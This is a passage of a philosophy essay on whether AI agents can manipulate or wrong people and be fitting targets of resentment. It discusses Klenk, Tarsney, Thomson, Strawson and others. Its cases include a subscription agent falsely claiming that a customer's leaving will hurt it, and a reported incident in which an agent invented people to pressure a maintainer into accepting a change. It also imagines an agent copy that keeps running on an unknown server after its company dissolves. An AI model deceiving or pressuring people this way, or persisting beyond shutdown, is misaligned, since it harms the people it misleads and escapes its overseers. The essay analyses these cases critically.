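Gibert's definition doesn't mention what the influencer intends or believes, so it doesn't require an author with any particular state of mind. It does mention rights, which she describes as rights against interference by other people. A draught that slams a door, for example, doesn't infringe anyone's right to leave the room. For the customer's right to be infringed, someone must have a duty not to interfere, and Gibert's account doesn't settle whether the agent can have that duty or only the company can.

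Parmer defends the view that manipulation is wrong by default, that is, wrong unless something special makes it permissible. He says the hostage taker is no counterexample, because nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up is wrong by default. He doubts that everyone will accept Gibert's verdicts on sales tactics and trash talk. Where such tactics are acceptable, he thinks the reason may be that the people involved are taking part in a competition that has shared benefits and whose conventions allow the tactics. He also objects that Gibert invokes a right against being misled without offering a general theory of which rights people have.

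The complaint seems fair, but version A doesn't depend on it, because a claim to be hurt is objectionable on either view if it was selected regardless of whether it was true. Gibert and Parmer would disagree more about an agent that mentioned an expensive plan first to make the customer's current fee look small. The saleswoman does something similar, and Gibert would probably see nothing wrong with it. Parmer could reply that a customer who calls to cancel hasn't entered any competition.

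### Moral agents without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders argue that a system can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality". They define an agent as something that responds to its environment, can change its state without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil.

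Whether a system meets these conditions depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features that an observer takes into account. One of their examples is Menace, a machine that Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads to play noughts and crosses. It has a box for each of about 300 positions and picks each move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a defeat it loses a bead for each move it made, and after a win it gains beads. Menace is an agent at the level of someone who sees only a series of games, because its way of playing changes, but not at the level of someone who can also see the beads, because it follows one fixed procedure throughout.

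They define a moral agent's goodness by a threshold. If o₁, …, oₙ are the observed features, f is a function that combines them into a score, and t is a tolerance that people have agreed on, the agent is good if

f(o₁, …, oₙ) ≤ t

at all times, and evil if it ever exceeds t. For an email filter, f could be the percentage of messages that it misfiles. For the subscription agent, it could be the percentage of cancelling customers to whom it claims to have feelings. With t at zero, the call in version A would be enough to make the agent evil in this sense.

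Floridi and Sanders concede that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame such a system. They call it accountable, meaning that it is the source of the good or evil, but not responsible, which would require the right intentional states. Oedipus was the source of his father's death although he tried to avoid killing him, and a rescue dog may save a life while it thinks it is playing a game. An accountable system can be modified, isolated or deleted, but none of these measures punishes it.

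They are right that people can evaluate conduct without blaming anyone, as the four-year-old's parents do. But being the source of something bad is not the same as breaking a requirement. A dog that knocks over a child is the source of a harm, but calling the dog accountable doesn't show that it did wrong. *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots* adopts a similar "behaviourist conception" of moral agency for its own purposes, without claiming that it is the correct one.

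The level of abstraction is also a problem because it makes the verdict depend on what the observer can see, much as plain instrumentalism does. Floridi and Sanders could say that some levels suit a given purpose better than others, but it would still be strange if the agent no longer counted as having done wrong once the company published the agent's code.

### Talbot, Jenkins and Purves

Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves reach the opposite conclusion in "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing" (2017). According to Semler (2025), they reason that robots lack phenomenal consciousness (there is nothing it is like to be a robot) and so cannot have the mental capacities that moral agency needs. If moral requirements apply only to moral agents, a robot can't violate them, so its acts can be better or worse, as a landslide can, but not wrong.

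Talbot and colleagues conclude from this that it would be better if robots acted to produce the best results, even if people should not always do so. Many people think that a person may not kill one bystander to save five, but a robot that killed the one would not be breaking that rule. They add that it can still be wrong for people to build such a robot. In version A, they would say that the sentence had a bad effect but the agent did nothing wrong, and they could still criticise the company for using the agent.

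Part of this dispute is about the term "moral agent". Brey (2014) finds that definitions tend to emphasise a capacity to reason and act with reference to right and wrong, an expectation that one will keep to moral standards, and responsibility for one's actions. These don't always occur together. The four-year-old has some of the capacity, and adults expect her to keep to some of the standards, but she isn't yet responsible in the way an adult is. So even if a system isn't a full moral agent, it may still be able to do wrong.

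### What it takes to break a requirement

The disputed premise is that something that cannot grasp a requirement cannot break it. The main argument for this premise is that requirements are supposed to guide conduct. If nothing about a system could make it take a requirement into account, then saying it ought to have acted differently means only, as with bad weather, that a different event would have been better.

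It is difficult to say how much an agent must understand for a moral requirement to apply to it. Some philosophers think that severe psychopaths can't understand why other people's suffering matters, and exempt them from blame for that reason. Yet a psychopath who tortures someone surely acts wrongly. He knows that torture is forbidden and is able to refrain, and this seems to be enough for the requirement to apply to him. If so, an agent can break a requirement without fully understanding its point, and Talbot and colleagues would need another reason to think that only conscious agents can break one.

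A language model agent might meet a standard like the psychopath's. A tester could add a rule to the company's prompt against keeping customers by claiming to have feelings, and see which appeals the agent stops making. If it stops saying that it is "hurt" but starts saying that it will miss chatting with them, the rule is working like a word filter. If it also stops making appeals that nobody listed, such as a story about a manager who will be upset, it has apparently picked up what the rule is about.

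In replays of the UK AISI incident, an explicit prohibition usually stopped Mythos 5, but evidence that the maintainer was a real person did not. This is a little evidence that the model is more sensitive to orders than to the reasons behind them. A defender of the premise will say that an order is not a moral requirement, and that a system that responds only to orders has not grasped a moral requirement.

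A judge without such tests for the subscription agent can still reach a limited verdict. A cancellation handler may not tell lonely customers that leaving will hurt them if the handler would say so whether or not it was true. That standard comes with the job, and the call in version A did not meet it. It remains open whether the agent violated the standard or the standard applied only to the company that gave the agent the job.

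## Whether the target is wronged regardless of the system's mind

The customer in version A wants to know whether she has a complaint or just had bad luck. She may not care whether the standard for handling cancellations bound the agent or only the company. Patient-centred accounts seem to suit her question because they start from what happened to her, but a judge who finds that the call wronged her must also be able to say who owed her a duty and broke it.

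### Klenk on being manipulated

Most accounts of manipulation describe what a manipulator does. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, asks what it takes to be manipulated, and argues that people can be manipulated even if nothing that influenced them can act manipulatively. He says the difference is easy to miss because "manipulation" can refer to a process or to its result.

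On his account, behaviour is manipulated if and only if, and because, an injustice explains it in the right way. "Behaviour" includes beliefs, desires and emotions. An injustice is any violation of a right or entitlement, even a minor one.

Klenk supports the account with variations on *Othello*. In the play, Iago plants false clues that Othello's wife, Desdemona, is unfaithful, and Othello believes them and kills her. If she really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how Iago led him to it. Whether a belief is manipulated must therefore depend on how it came about. If Iago had instead been honest, and Othello had got the same idea from a bad dream or the onset of insanity, the killing would have been just as terrible, but nobody would say that Othello was manipulated. Klenk concludes that manipulated behaviour requires an injustice.

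In the last variation, Iago is a cyborg, like Ava, the android in the film *Ex Machina* who pretends to love an engineer so that he will help her escape. Klenk thinks Othello's state of mind would still be flawed in the same way. If so, we can know that Othello was manipulated without knowing what Iago is or what he is capable of.

An injustice can be among the causes of someone's behaviour without explaining it in the way manipulation requires. Klenk borrows an example from David Enoch, in which a hostage locked in a cellar with a piano plays to pass the time and develops a passion for it. Her passion isn't manipulated, Klenk says, because it would have developed in similar circumstances without the injustice. The same would be true of the customer if she grew fond of the service during the six months.

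This test leaves unclear which circumstances count as "similar". The hostage might have taken up the piano if a landslide had trapped her in the same cellar. But Othello might also have believed Desdemona unfaithful if an honest Iago had found the same clues and misread them. If the landslide counts as "similar circumstances", it is hard to see why the honest mistake doesn't, and then Othello's belief isn't manipulated either. Klenk acknowledges that a full assessment would need a longer discussion of what makes an explanation relevant.

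The definition also seems to cover too much. Someone who hands over his wallet at gunpoint does so because of an injustice, but that is coercion, which Klenk distinguishes from manipulation. Klenk could add that the injustice must affect the victim in a certain way, perhaps by bypassing the victim's judgement. But he would then be relying on the kind of process he thinks is only loosely connected with being manipulated.

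Neither difficulty matters much for version A. The customer rang to cancel and hesitated on hearing the sentence, so the sentence probably made the difference, and it left her free to repeat her request. But Klenk's account doesn't tell the judge whether the sentence was an injustice. Klenk says that a chess player who feints on one side of the board and attacks on the other doesn't manipulate the opponent, because the rules allow feints. He has to decide whether the feint was unjust before he can decide whether it was manipulative. So the judge can't use the account to argue that the customer was manipulated and therefore wronged, because to show manipulation the judge would first need to know that someone or something had violated the customer's rights.

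### Injustice without a culprit

The cyborg and the dream give Othello the same false belief. If the cyborg has no mind, Klenk needs another reason to count its influence, but not the dream's, as an injustice. He suggests that Iago frustrated Othello's entitlement to the truth. But if that is an entitlement to have true beliefs, the dream frustrates it too. If it is an entitlement not to be deceived by others, there must be someone who has a duty not to deceive him. The cyborg example may be persuasive mainly because we picture a schemer like Ava. If a talking doll that nobody had put in Othello's room happened to repeat a rumour about Desdemona, its influence would seem much more like the dream's.

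Klenk gives two arguments that an injustice doesn't need a culprit. One uses the philosopher Miranda Fricker's concept of hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when a gap in shared language prevents members of a group from making sense of their own experience. Before the term "sexual harassment" was in use, many women couldn't adequately describe what was happening to them, partly because women had too little power to shape the common vocabulary. No particular person did this to them. People may have contributed to the gap at some point, but Klenk says their contribution is most likely not needed to explain its effects today.

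The other argument is about affordances, the ways an object makes some thoughts and actions more likely and others less likely. A gun in the room makes a heated argument more likely to end in a death, though the gun has no intentions. Klenk's example of unjust affordances comes from Langdon Winner, who described underpasses so low that they kept certain classes of people from reaching places of recreation. Klenk argues that if every citizen is entitled to visit the public beach, the underpasses violate that entitlement, and the architecture manipulates the people who stay at home. "Obstructs" would be a more natural word than "manipulates", but the example suggests that a structure can be unjust without having a mind.

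It is less clear that either injustice could exist without people. Klenk reports that the underpasses were built low on purpose. If a natural rock arch had blocked the road, a complaint of injustice would presumably be about a city that could have built another road. The gap in language was unjust, and not just unfortunate, because of how people had distributed power among themselves. An influence can therefore be unjust even if nothing with a mind is exerting it at the time. But if only responsible agents can commit injustices, the injustice still depends on the minds of the people behind the system.

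Towards the end of the chapter, Klenk accepts that if people can be manipulated without a manipulator, some questions about who is responsible may have no satisfactory answer. He adds that we can still ask whether the technology's inventors and deployers are responsible, just as doubts about whether soldiers are responsible don't absolve their superiors. He also thinks the ethics of technology should concentrate on who is responsible for preventing such cases in future.

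This is a sensible answer about responsibility, but the objector wants to know what makes the customer's experience an injustice, whoever is responsible for it. If it was an injustice because the company owed her something, then the account does depend on beings with minds, but only as bearers of duties. The judge therefore doesn't have to show that any of them wanted to manipulate anyone. This is an advantage if *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) is right that unintended manipulation may turn out to be a greater risk than people who use AI to manipulate on purpose.

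### Tarsney's standard

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a test for manipulation and deception that requires neither that the system have a mind nor that an injustice be established first. On this test, an AI system's statement is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move a person's behaviour further from what she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. It is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move her beliefs further from what she would endorse under those conditions.

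Someone is in semi-ideal conditions if she has been presented with all the relevant publicly available information and has had enough time to think, given how difficult the question is. Tarsney does not assume that she understands the information or reasons well. He wants conditions that researchers could create or approximate, so that they could find out what people would endorse without having to decide what is rational or good.

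The word "endorse" matters because a fully informed customer would have no reason to look up the cancellation terms, while the actual customer might have good reason to. So the test is what she would approve of for herself as she actually is, not what she would do if fully informed.

For beliefs, Tarsney measures distance with probabilities. Suppose the customer thinks there is a 2% chance that her leaving would hurt the speaker, and would raise that to 5% after reading what is publicly known about such systems. If the sentence raises her estimate to 60%, it moves her from 3 percentage points away from the informed estimate to 55, and it is deceptive if it tends to have that effect. A statement can therefore be deceptive even when it moves someone in the right direction, if it moves them much too far. For choices, he uses a ranking. Suppose the customer would have cancelled without the sentence.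 If she would rank staying below cancelling from the semi-ideal position, a sentence that tends to make her stay is manipulative.

The company could test this in version A by having one group of callers speak to the agent and another to a line that simply processes cancellations. It could then show the callers who stayed how training had selected the agent's replies, and ask them a week later whether they approved of their choice. Tarsney thinks testing whole models this way is unrealistic because each would take thousands of hours of human work, but testing one kind of call would take much less.

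He leaves out mental states mainly because it is controversial whether AI systems have any, and because a system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous either way. He finds even the "as if" definition by Carroll and colleagues too demanding, since a system's behaviour might fit no coherent set of incentives and still push people consistently in one direction. In a footnote, he allows that a system's mental states may matter to whether it is blameworthy.

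Tarsney and Klenk disagree about the version of *Othello* in which Desdemona is unfaithful. If the available evidence would have convinced Othello anyway, Iago's lies move him towards the belief that he would endorse. The lies are not deceptive by Tarsney's standard, but Klenk counts the belief as manipulated. A similar case could arise in version A. A lonely customer might decide, after a week with all the facts, that she was glad to have kept the subscription because she liked having someone to call. If customers like her would generally say the same, the sentence would not be manipulative with respect to her choice by Tarsney's standard. She might still object to having been told something without regard for its truth, and Tarsney's standard for choices does not account for that objection.

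An act can fail the test without harming anyone. Tarsney wants the test to rule out paternalism, such as exaggerating the short-term benefits of exercise. If a man would still endorse not exercising after a week with the medical evidence, an exaggeration that gets him to the gym has manipulated him, even though it may only have benefited him.

A statement can also fail the test without wronging anyone. Imagine a passer-by who has good reason to trust a bus timetable that went out of date that morning. If he tells a stranger to wait for the 9.15, he moves her away from the choice she would endorse if she had the public information in front of her. She loses an hour, but he hasn't wronged her. An AI system that gave her the same advice from the same timetable would make a deceptive statement by Tarsney's definition, but it would be odd if she had a complaint against the system and not against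 the man.

Tarsney offers the definitions for use in norms for AI, which he thinks should be stricter than the norms for people. People forgive a lawyer who professes confidence in a client she privately doubts, partly because they expect it and know how to discount it. They have no such experience with AI systems, which can also tailor messages to millions of people at once. These are good reasons to impose a standard on somebody, and once a standard exists, breaking it can be a wrong. But the reasons apply to developers, companies and regulators. The definitions identify the outputs that the standard should prevent, but they don't settle who owes it to the customer to prevent them.

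### Falling stones and falling people

If things without agency could violate rights, the judge could say that the agent itself wronged the customer, whatever its mind was like. Philosophers have debated this possibility in the ethics of self-defence. In another case from Thomson's *Self-Defense* (1991), a villain pushes a heavy man off a cliff towards a woman lying on a deck below. If he lands on her, he will survive and she will die. She can save herself only by shifting an awning so that it deflects him onto the road, which will kill him. Thomson thinks she is permitted to shift it.

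Her explanation is that the man is about to violate the woman's right not to be killed, and therefore lacks a right that she not kill him. She first argues that a person can violate a right without being at fault. Her example is a driver who tries to run someone over because a villain has injected him with a drug that made him temporarily insane. The driver has an excellent excuse, but he is surely not morally at liberty to kill his victim. In the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's terms, this means that the victim has a claim that he not kill her, so he violates her right if he does, even though he is not at fault. Thomson thinks that violating a right requires neither fault nor agency, so the falling man can do it too, whether a villain or a gust of wind sent him over the edge.

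Thomson finds some support in Frances Kamm's observation that if the man could steer as he fell, he would have to sacrifice more to avoid landing on the woman than a bystander would have to sacrifice to save her. This makes sense if landing on her would violate her right and failing to save her would not. But a man who can steer has some control over what he does to her, so the observation is weak evidence about a man who has none.

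McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, explains why many philosophers reject Thomson's view. Even on her account of rights, for one person to have a right is for others to be morally constrained in how they act. A falling boulder or a charging tiger can't be morally constrained, so it can't violate a right. McMahan argues that a person can be constrained only in exercising responsible agency, and the falling man isn't exercising any, so he can't violate a right either. McMahan accepts that the man therefore isn't liable to be killed. Otsuka (1994), in *Killing the innocent in self-defense*, likewise held that killing him would be wrong because he is morally no different from an innocent bystander.

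The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* notes that many people find this too restrictive. Their reluctance to tell the woman that she must lie there and die is the best evidence for Thomson's view. The subscription case provides no such evidence. Thomson needs the man to be violating a right to explain how he can lack the ordinary right not to be killed. Nobody needs a comparable explanation of why the customer may hang up on the agent, or why the company may switch it off, unless the agent has a right to keep talking or running.

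Thomson's argument may not extend to the agent. She says that a piano that falls on someone kills the victim, but not that it violates the victim's rights. If agency isn't required, she needs another way to distinguish the man from the piano. The obvious difference is that he is a person, who has duties to others even while he can't act on them. Nobody has shown that the agent ever has such duties, so it may be more like the piano than the man.

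The ascribed goal does make the agent less like a falling object. According to the weblog post *Libertarianism without inequality (4)*, Otsuka distinguishes innocent threats, who endanger someone only as physical objects, from innocent aggressors, who have formed designs against her. The recording in version C resembles an innocent threat. If the tests support ascribing the goal, the agent in version A is more like an aggressor, because it adapts what it says to the customer's replies. But McMahan requires the agent to be responsible, and adapting to someone's replies doesn't establish responsibility.

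*Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion* defines an intrusion as a failure to satisfy the conditions that a right sets, without the right-holder's permission. If the intruder didn't make a sufficiently autonomous choice, as when an infant hits someone, the intrusion is neither just nor unjust. The definition is about people, but a judge could extend it to the agent. She could then say that the customer had a right to decide about her subscription without false appeals, and that the agent's sentence intruded on that decision, without saying that the agent wronged the customer. If this were a complete account of the case, there would be no injustice, and by Klenk's definition the customer wouldn't have been manipulated.

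### The deployer's duty

On the view McMahan describes, a right has to constrain someone, so the customer's complaint has to be against someone. Jongepier and Klenk observe that people manipulated by another person typically know who did it, but that online it may not even make sense to ask. The customer's case is easier than many because the company chose to have the agent take her call.

If a wrong requires someone who owed the target a duty, the most plausible candidate is the company. A tenant who falls through a rotten staircase may have a complaint against her landlord, who owed her safe stairs, even though a staircase can't have duties. Similarly, a company that lets customers cancel by phone owes them a line that doesn't mislead them into staying. It would owe them this if a clerk answered the calls, and it can't escape the duty by giving the job to a system that can't have duties.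 If anything, the company then bears more of the duty, because a clerk would also have owed customers honesty himself.

How much this reply establishes depends on what the duty requires. If the company owes its customers a phone line that doesn't mislead them, it wronged the customer in all three versions, including the one with the forgotten recording. If it owes them only reasonable care to avoid misleading them, whether it wronged her depends partly on what it could have foreseen. The stricter duty seems right for a plainly misleading sentence in the company's own phone menu. A customer who hears a false cancellation fee there has a complaint even if a careful contractor made the mistake, though she may have less reason to be angry. The stricter duty is less plausible if it covers every unforeseeable remark a system might make.

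Under either duty, the company can wrong the customer without having intended to influence her in this way. The judge has to know what the agent said, that it had no bearing on the customer's reasons for leaving, that it influenced her, and what the company owed her. The judge doesn't need to know whether the agent has a genuine intention or to ascribe a goal to it.

The reply fails where no one has deployed the system. Suppose a company dissolves, but a copy of its agent keeps phoning people from a server that nobody knows about. The people it misleads are as misinformed and lose as much money as the customer in version A. Arguably, the former owners should have shut it down, or the state should have made them. But if they took every reasonable step and the copy survived through a freak fault, there may be nobody who broke a duty to the people it calls. Whether those people were wronged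 or only harmed then depends on whether the agent can owe them anything.

### Pressure that fails

The customer stayed, but the maintainer in the UK AISI incident refused the change that the agent was pressing him to accept. If only results mattered, there would be nothing to object to, since he did what he would have done anyway. But Klenk distinguishes manipulative acts from manipulated behaviour, so the agent's act could still be manipulative even though it failed.

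However, a refusal also causes trouble for his definition. Suppose Othello sees through Iago and throws him out of the house because of his scheming. The scheming is an injustice, and Othello wouldn't have thrown him out without it. The definition then seems to count throwing Iago out as manipulated behaviour, which is absurd. Klenk could answer that Othello was always disposed to throw out liars and that the injustice only gave him the occasion. But in the play Othello was presumably disposed to jealousy before Iago gave him an occasion for it, so the same answer would suggest that his jealous behaviour wasn't manipulated either. It would be better to require that the influence served to produce that kind of behaviour. The agent's influence served to get the change accepted, so the maintainer's refusal would not count as manipulated. An ascribed goal can help because it is evidence of what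 the influence was for.

Tarsney's standard can condemn the pressure even though it failed, because the standard depends on what a statement tends to do. If the same messages would lead many maintainers to accept a harmful change, they are manipulative. But his definition refers to the statement's "addressee", and it is unclear whether this means maintainers in general or this one in particular. If this maintainer is unusually careful, the messages may have had no tendency to persuade him. The general reading is clearly better for regulating a system, since the system's next target may be less careful. However, it seems strange to decide whether this man has a complaint by considering what would have happened to somebody else.

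Agent-centred accounts can easily explain failed manipulation. On Noggle's account, for example, manipulating is a kind of trying, and a clerk whose customer says "I don't care, please cancel it" has tried as hard as one who succeeds. For the same reason, these accounts rely more on the system's goal when the pressure fails. Someone judging a successful attempt can point to what happened to the customer, but after a failure there may be little to point to except what the speaker was trying to do. A sceptic can deny that a system with a merely ascribed goal was trying to do anything.

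McMahan describes a villain who slowly squeezes the trigger of a gun that both he and his victim reasonably believe to be loaded. The gun is empty, so he poses no threat. McMahan still thinks she wouldn't wrong him by killing him, because he is culpably attempting to murder her. McMahan is discussing what may be done to the villain, but the case also suggests why a failed attempt can wrong its target. If a sleepwalker squeezed the trigger of the same empty gun, the victim's only complaint would be that he frightened her. Culpability seems to make the difference, so if the agent in the UK AISI incident is not culpable, the maintainer's complaint against it is much weaker than it would be against a person who had done the same things.

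He may still have a complaint, because the agent invented people to pressure him. If he had a right not to be lied to, someone may have owed it to him to prevent this, even if he never believed the lies. If he had only a right not to be misled, it was violated only if the lies deceived him, at least for a while. A right not to be lied to is plausible between people, because someone who lies to another person disregards him even if the lie fails. It is harder to say what a lie expresses when it comes from a system without attitudes, apart from the carelessness of whoever let the system write to him.

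The people who ran the agent, by contrast, owed those outside the exercise reasonable protection from it. A person can break such a duty without hurting anyone, as a driver can by speeding past a school. If they took too little care, they wronged the maintainer by exposing him to the pressure. Similarly, a customer in version A who laughs at the sentence and cancels has lost nothing, but she can still object that the company exposed her to a system that would produce whatever text kept people paying.

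## Whether the system is a fitting target of resentment

When the customer in version A learns that the voice was software, she may be angry with the company and may also stay angry with the voice. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, separates two kinds of anger. If his phone crashes while he is buying running shoes on special offer, he has good reason to be angry about missing the offer, but taking revenge on the phone would make no sense. The other kind, which he calls agential anger, covers resentment and indignation. It comes with an urge to retaliate and fits only an agent who has treated someone badly.

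The customer has lost six months' fees, so the first kind of anger fits. The second kind may be understandable without being fitting, and Tollon points out that people often keep feeling an emotion after deciding it doesn't fit. This leaves open whether the agent's ascribed goal gives her a reason to resent it.

### Resentment and its withdrawal

Strawson (1962), in *Freedom and Resentment*, asked whether anyone could be responsible if determinism is true (roughly, if earlier causes fix everything people do). He described how people react to each other in everyday life instead of looking for a special kind of freedom. If someone treads on your hand out of contempt, it may hurt no more than if he did it by accident while trying to help you, but you will resent it far more. Resentment is a response to the quality of his will, meaning the good will, ill will or indifference he shows towards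 you.

People demand a reasonable degree of good will from each other. They feel resentment when they don't get it, indignation when somebody else doesn't, and guilt when they fail to show it. Sometimes the attitude is most of the injury, as with an insult. The clerk in version B costs the customer money and also insults her by treating her loneliness as a way to earn a bonus. The agent in version A costs her the same amount, but it insults her only if it has an attitude towards her.

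Strawson held that people withdraw resentment in response to excuses and exemptions. An excuse such as "he was pushed" shows that the injury didn't come from a lack of good will. An exemption such as "he's only a child" tends to replace the participant attitude, which people take toward each other in a relationship, with an objective attitude. They then see him as something to manage, train or avoid. The objective attitude can include fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson said that people can fight or negotiate with someone they see this way, but can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

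He also noticed that people can take the objective attitude towards normal adults, whether for policy, out of curiosity or as a rest from the strains of involvement. A hospital manager can study her nurses' mistakes much as she studies equipment failures, and the nurses are no less responsible for those mistakes. So to show that resenting the agent is a mistake, the company's engineers would have to show that it can't take part in the kind of relationship where resentment is appropriate, and treating it as a mechanism doesn't show this.

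### Whether the practice or the capacities come first

Carty (2025), in *Revisiting Response-Dependent Responsibility*, defends the view that someone is morally responsible if and only if, and because, reactive attitudes such as resentment towards them are appropriate. On the rival view, certain capacities make someone responsible, and resentment is appropriate only in response to them. An ascribed goal seems more likely to make an AI system blameworthy on Carty's view. People readily resent something when they read its behaviour as aimed at them, and if an agent is responsible because resentment towards it is appropriate, there may be nothing more to find out about its mind.

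If resentment counts as "appropriate" whenever people commonly react with it, the view has the strange result that responsibility depends on local custom. In 1386 the authorities in Falaise, Normandy, executed a sow for killing a child. If everyone in the town sincerely blamed her, she would have been responsible for the death, but an identical sow that killed a child in a town with different customs would not have been.

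"Appropriate" could instead refer to the standards by which people correct their own reactions, but those standards already concern the target's capacities. Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, imagine being harmed by someone whose severe developmental disability isn't apparent. On learning of the disability, the injured person would decide that the resentment had been misplaced all along. A customer who took the agent for a clerk might well think the same when she finds out that it isn't one. So even if our practices come first, a judge who follows them still has to consider what the agent is able to do.

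The two views still differ on what would happen if the practice changed. Smith and Vickers discuss Mark Coeckelbergh's proposal to look at how people relate to AI systems and when they hold them responsible, instead of asking which properties the systems have. Suppose that in twenty years customers routinely resent phone agents and nobody corrects them. If the practice is all that matters, the agents will have become responsible without any change in how they work, which is as hard to believe as the verdict on the sow.

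Philosophers also disagree about how to read Strawson. Alvarez argues in *P. F. Strawson, Moral Theories and 'The Problem of Blame'* that some influential ideas drawn from his lecture misinterpret or distort it. McGeer (2014) ascribes to him a consequentialist position on which the practice is justified partly by its effects. Even if resenting an AI system had good effects, however, that would not show that the resentment was fitting. In *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020), Pamela Hieronymi finds in the lecture a picture of moral demands and relationships that most readers have missed.

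Smith and Vickers follow Hieronymi, who thinks the relevant capacities are those statistically ordinary among actual members of the moral community. This seems to imply that the standard for blame would drop if less capable beings became the majority. They deny this, saying that even if 55% of the world's population were three or younger, it would be wrong to blame a three-year-old for murder. That is surely right, but it suggests that statistics matter less to their account than its name implies. The standard comes from what capable adults can do, and it will not change however many phone agents there are.

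Whether resentment is fitting may be a matter of degree. Shawn Wang argues that people can be partly responsible, and that reactive attitudes such as resentment are too coarse to register small differences in responsibility. Carty replies that human emotions are fine-grained enough. If so, a little resentment might fit an agent with some of the relevant capacities, as a mild reproach fits a four-year-old.

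### Ill will, indifference and patterns that resemble them

The clerk doesn't care enough that his bonus will cost the customer six months' fees, but he doesn't want her to suffer. The agent's goal is only that she stay, so ill will is no more plausible in its case. Resentment in version A would therefore have to be a response to indifference.

People resent indifference from someone who could have taken their interests into account, so it makes no sense to resent a kettle. In the Blog of the APA's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), Elizabeth Cargile Williams describes resenting LinkedIn for its constant notifications and the long process of turning them down, and feeling "manipulated and used". Williams thinks that interactive machines express patterns of valuing that communicate good will, ill will or indifference, even if the machines have none of these attitudes.

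A mild realist may ask how such a pattern differs from real indifference, since if having a goal just is behaving in a certain way, being indifferent may be too. She can accept this and still doubt that version A shows enough of the pattern. Tollon, following David Shoemaker, says that anger is a fitting response to poor regard, where regard is the ability to weigh other people's interests. A tester could look for regard by varying what the callers stand to lose. Suppose the agent stops pressing callers who can't pay their rent, even when pressing would keep many of them, but continues to press lonely ones. It would then be giving some weight to some people's interests, and its treatment of lonely callers would look like disregard.

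Now suppose the agent presses every caller in the same way. A clerk who did this would seem callous, but a more likely explanation for the agent's behavior is that the callers' interests have no influence on what it says. An agent that shows consideration to nobody may therefore be a less fitting target of resentment than one that shows it selectively.

Tollon says that existing AI systems can't weigh interests in this way and so can't show poor regard. He published this in May 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and testers can now check the claim. Passing such a test wouldn't be conclusive, since training might have rewarded a system for treating callers gently when they are likely to complain to a regulator. But nobody has reported that the agent in version A passes one. The judge knows only that it tends to say whatever keeps people subscribed. This tendency has effects like those of the clerk's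 indifference, but the clerk also knows that he is taking advantage of someone and puts the thought aside.

The replays of the UK AISI incident come closer to justifying resentment, because evidence that the maintainer was a real person made little difference to what Mythos 5 did. But anyone judging the model would need to know whether it could have given his interests any weight without an explicit order to stop.

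Williams suggests a third stance, between the participant and objective attitudes, in which people appraise machines and feel some personal involvement with them without holding them responsible. Williams compares this to how people respond to art or video games. Strawson might not have objected, since he admitted that he was dealing in "crude dichotomies". On this view, the customer can rightly find the agent's sentence vile, as she might find a piece of propaganda, without the agent owing her an apology.

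### Blame that judges and blame that demands

Gary Watson's "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996) explains how one kind of blame can be appropriate without another. A woman who gives up her ideals for a dull, safe job may show herself to be timid. Her friends can think less of her for it, but they can't demand that she make amends. Their criticism rests on what Watson calls attributability, meaning that the act reflects her own values. Demands, and perhaps sanctions, require a second kind of responsibility, which he calls accountability. In "Responsibility and the Limits of Evil" (1987), he treated resentment as a form of moral address, which has a point only if the person addressed can understand it.

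Shoemaker adds answerability, which concerns the quality of someone's judgement. Tollon argues that AI systems are exempt from all three kinds.

Under attributability, the typical responses are admiration and disdain. Tollon might admire Table Mountain without crediting it with a good character. Disdain fits an attitude only if the attitude expresses what the agent cares about or is committed to. If a usually considerate man snaps at his partner after weeks of strain at work, his outburst doesn't show what he stands for. Tollon thinks AI systems care about nothing, and that any values they stand for depend on the people who designed and deployed them.

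A mild realist can judge the agent to some extent. "It will say anything that keeps people paying" may be true of the system, and it explains why the agent talked about being hurt. This criticism concerns what the act shows about the agent, and it doesn't require the agent to answer. But Version A supports something closer to harsh criticism of a product than to disdain for a person. The clerk puts his bonus ahead of honesty, which he presumably also cares about to some degree, whereas the agent, as far as anyone knows, cares about nothing that could have conflicted with its goal.

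The two kinds of blame also suit different targets. A judgement about a lasting tendency is best aimed at the model with its usual prompt. A demand for an answer has to reach the instance that spoke to the customer, which stopped running when the call ended.

On answerability, Tollon distinguishes explanations, which describe how a system produced its output, from justifications, which appeal to standards outside the system. He thinks AI systems can supply only explanations, and so have no judgement for anyone to assess. He also discusses Daniel Tigard's more modest idea of "technological answerability", on which a system should recognise when people want an answer and give them one. For example, Netflix could tell a user why it recommended a show. Tollon warns that companies might use satisfying answers of this kind to gloss over ethical problems.

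Language model agents do offer justifications. If asked why it told the customer it would be hurt, the agent might reply that it wanted to be open about how much it valued her business. This has the form of a justification, but training may have produced both the reply and the original statement because they help to keep customers. The tester could point out that being open would mean telling the customer it is software. If the agent agrees but carries on as before, the reason it gave had nothing to do with its conduct.

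Accountability has the most demanding conditions. Tollon says it includes a confrontation in which the injured person explains the grievance and the other can appreciate having done wrong. The customer could explain her grievance, but the tests have produced no evidence that the agent could appreciate having done wrong, so this kind of blame has no support in version A.

### Weak AI and strong AI

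Smith and Vickers reach a similar verdict about today's systems but think a different kind of system could be responsible. They define strong AI as AI that behaves indistinguishably from normal agents and has an inner life, and weak AI as AI that imitates human behaviour without having a will. On their account, an AI system is responsible if people are disposed to respond to it with reactive attitudes and it really has the capacities that full members of the moral community have. The main ones are the capacities to feel reactive attitudes, to recognise them in others as demands for better treatment, and to respond to those demands. They think a strong AI with these emotional capacities would be responsible, because being made of code is not a morally relevant difference.

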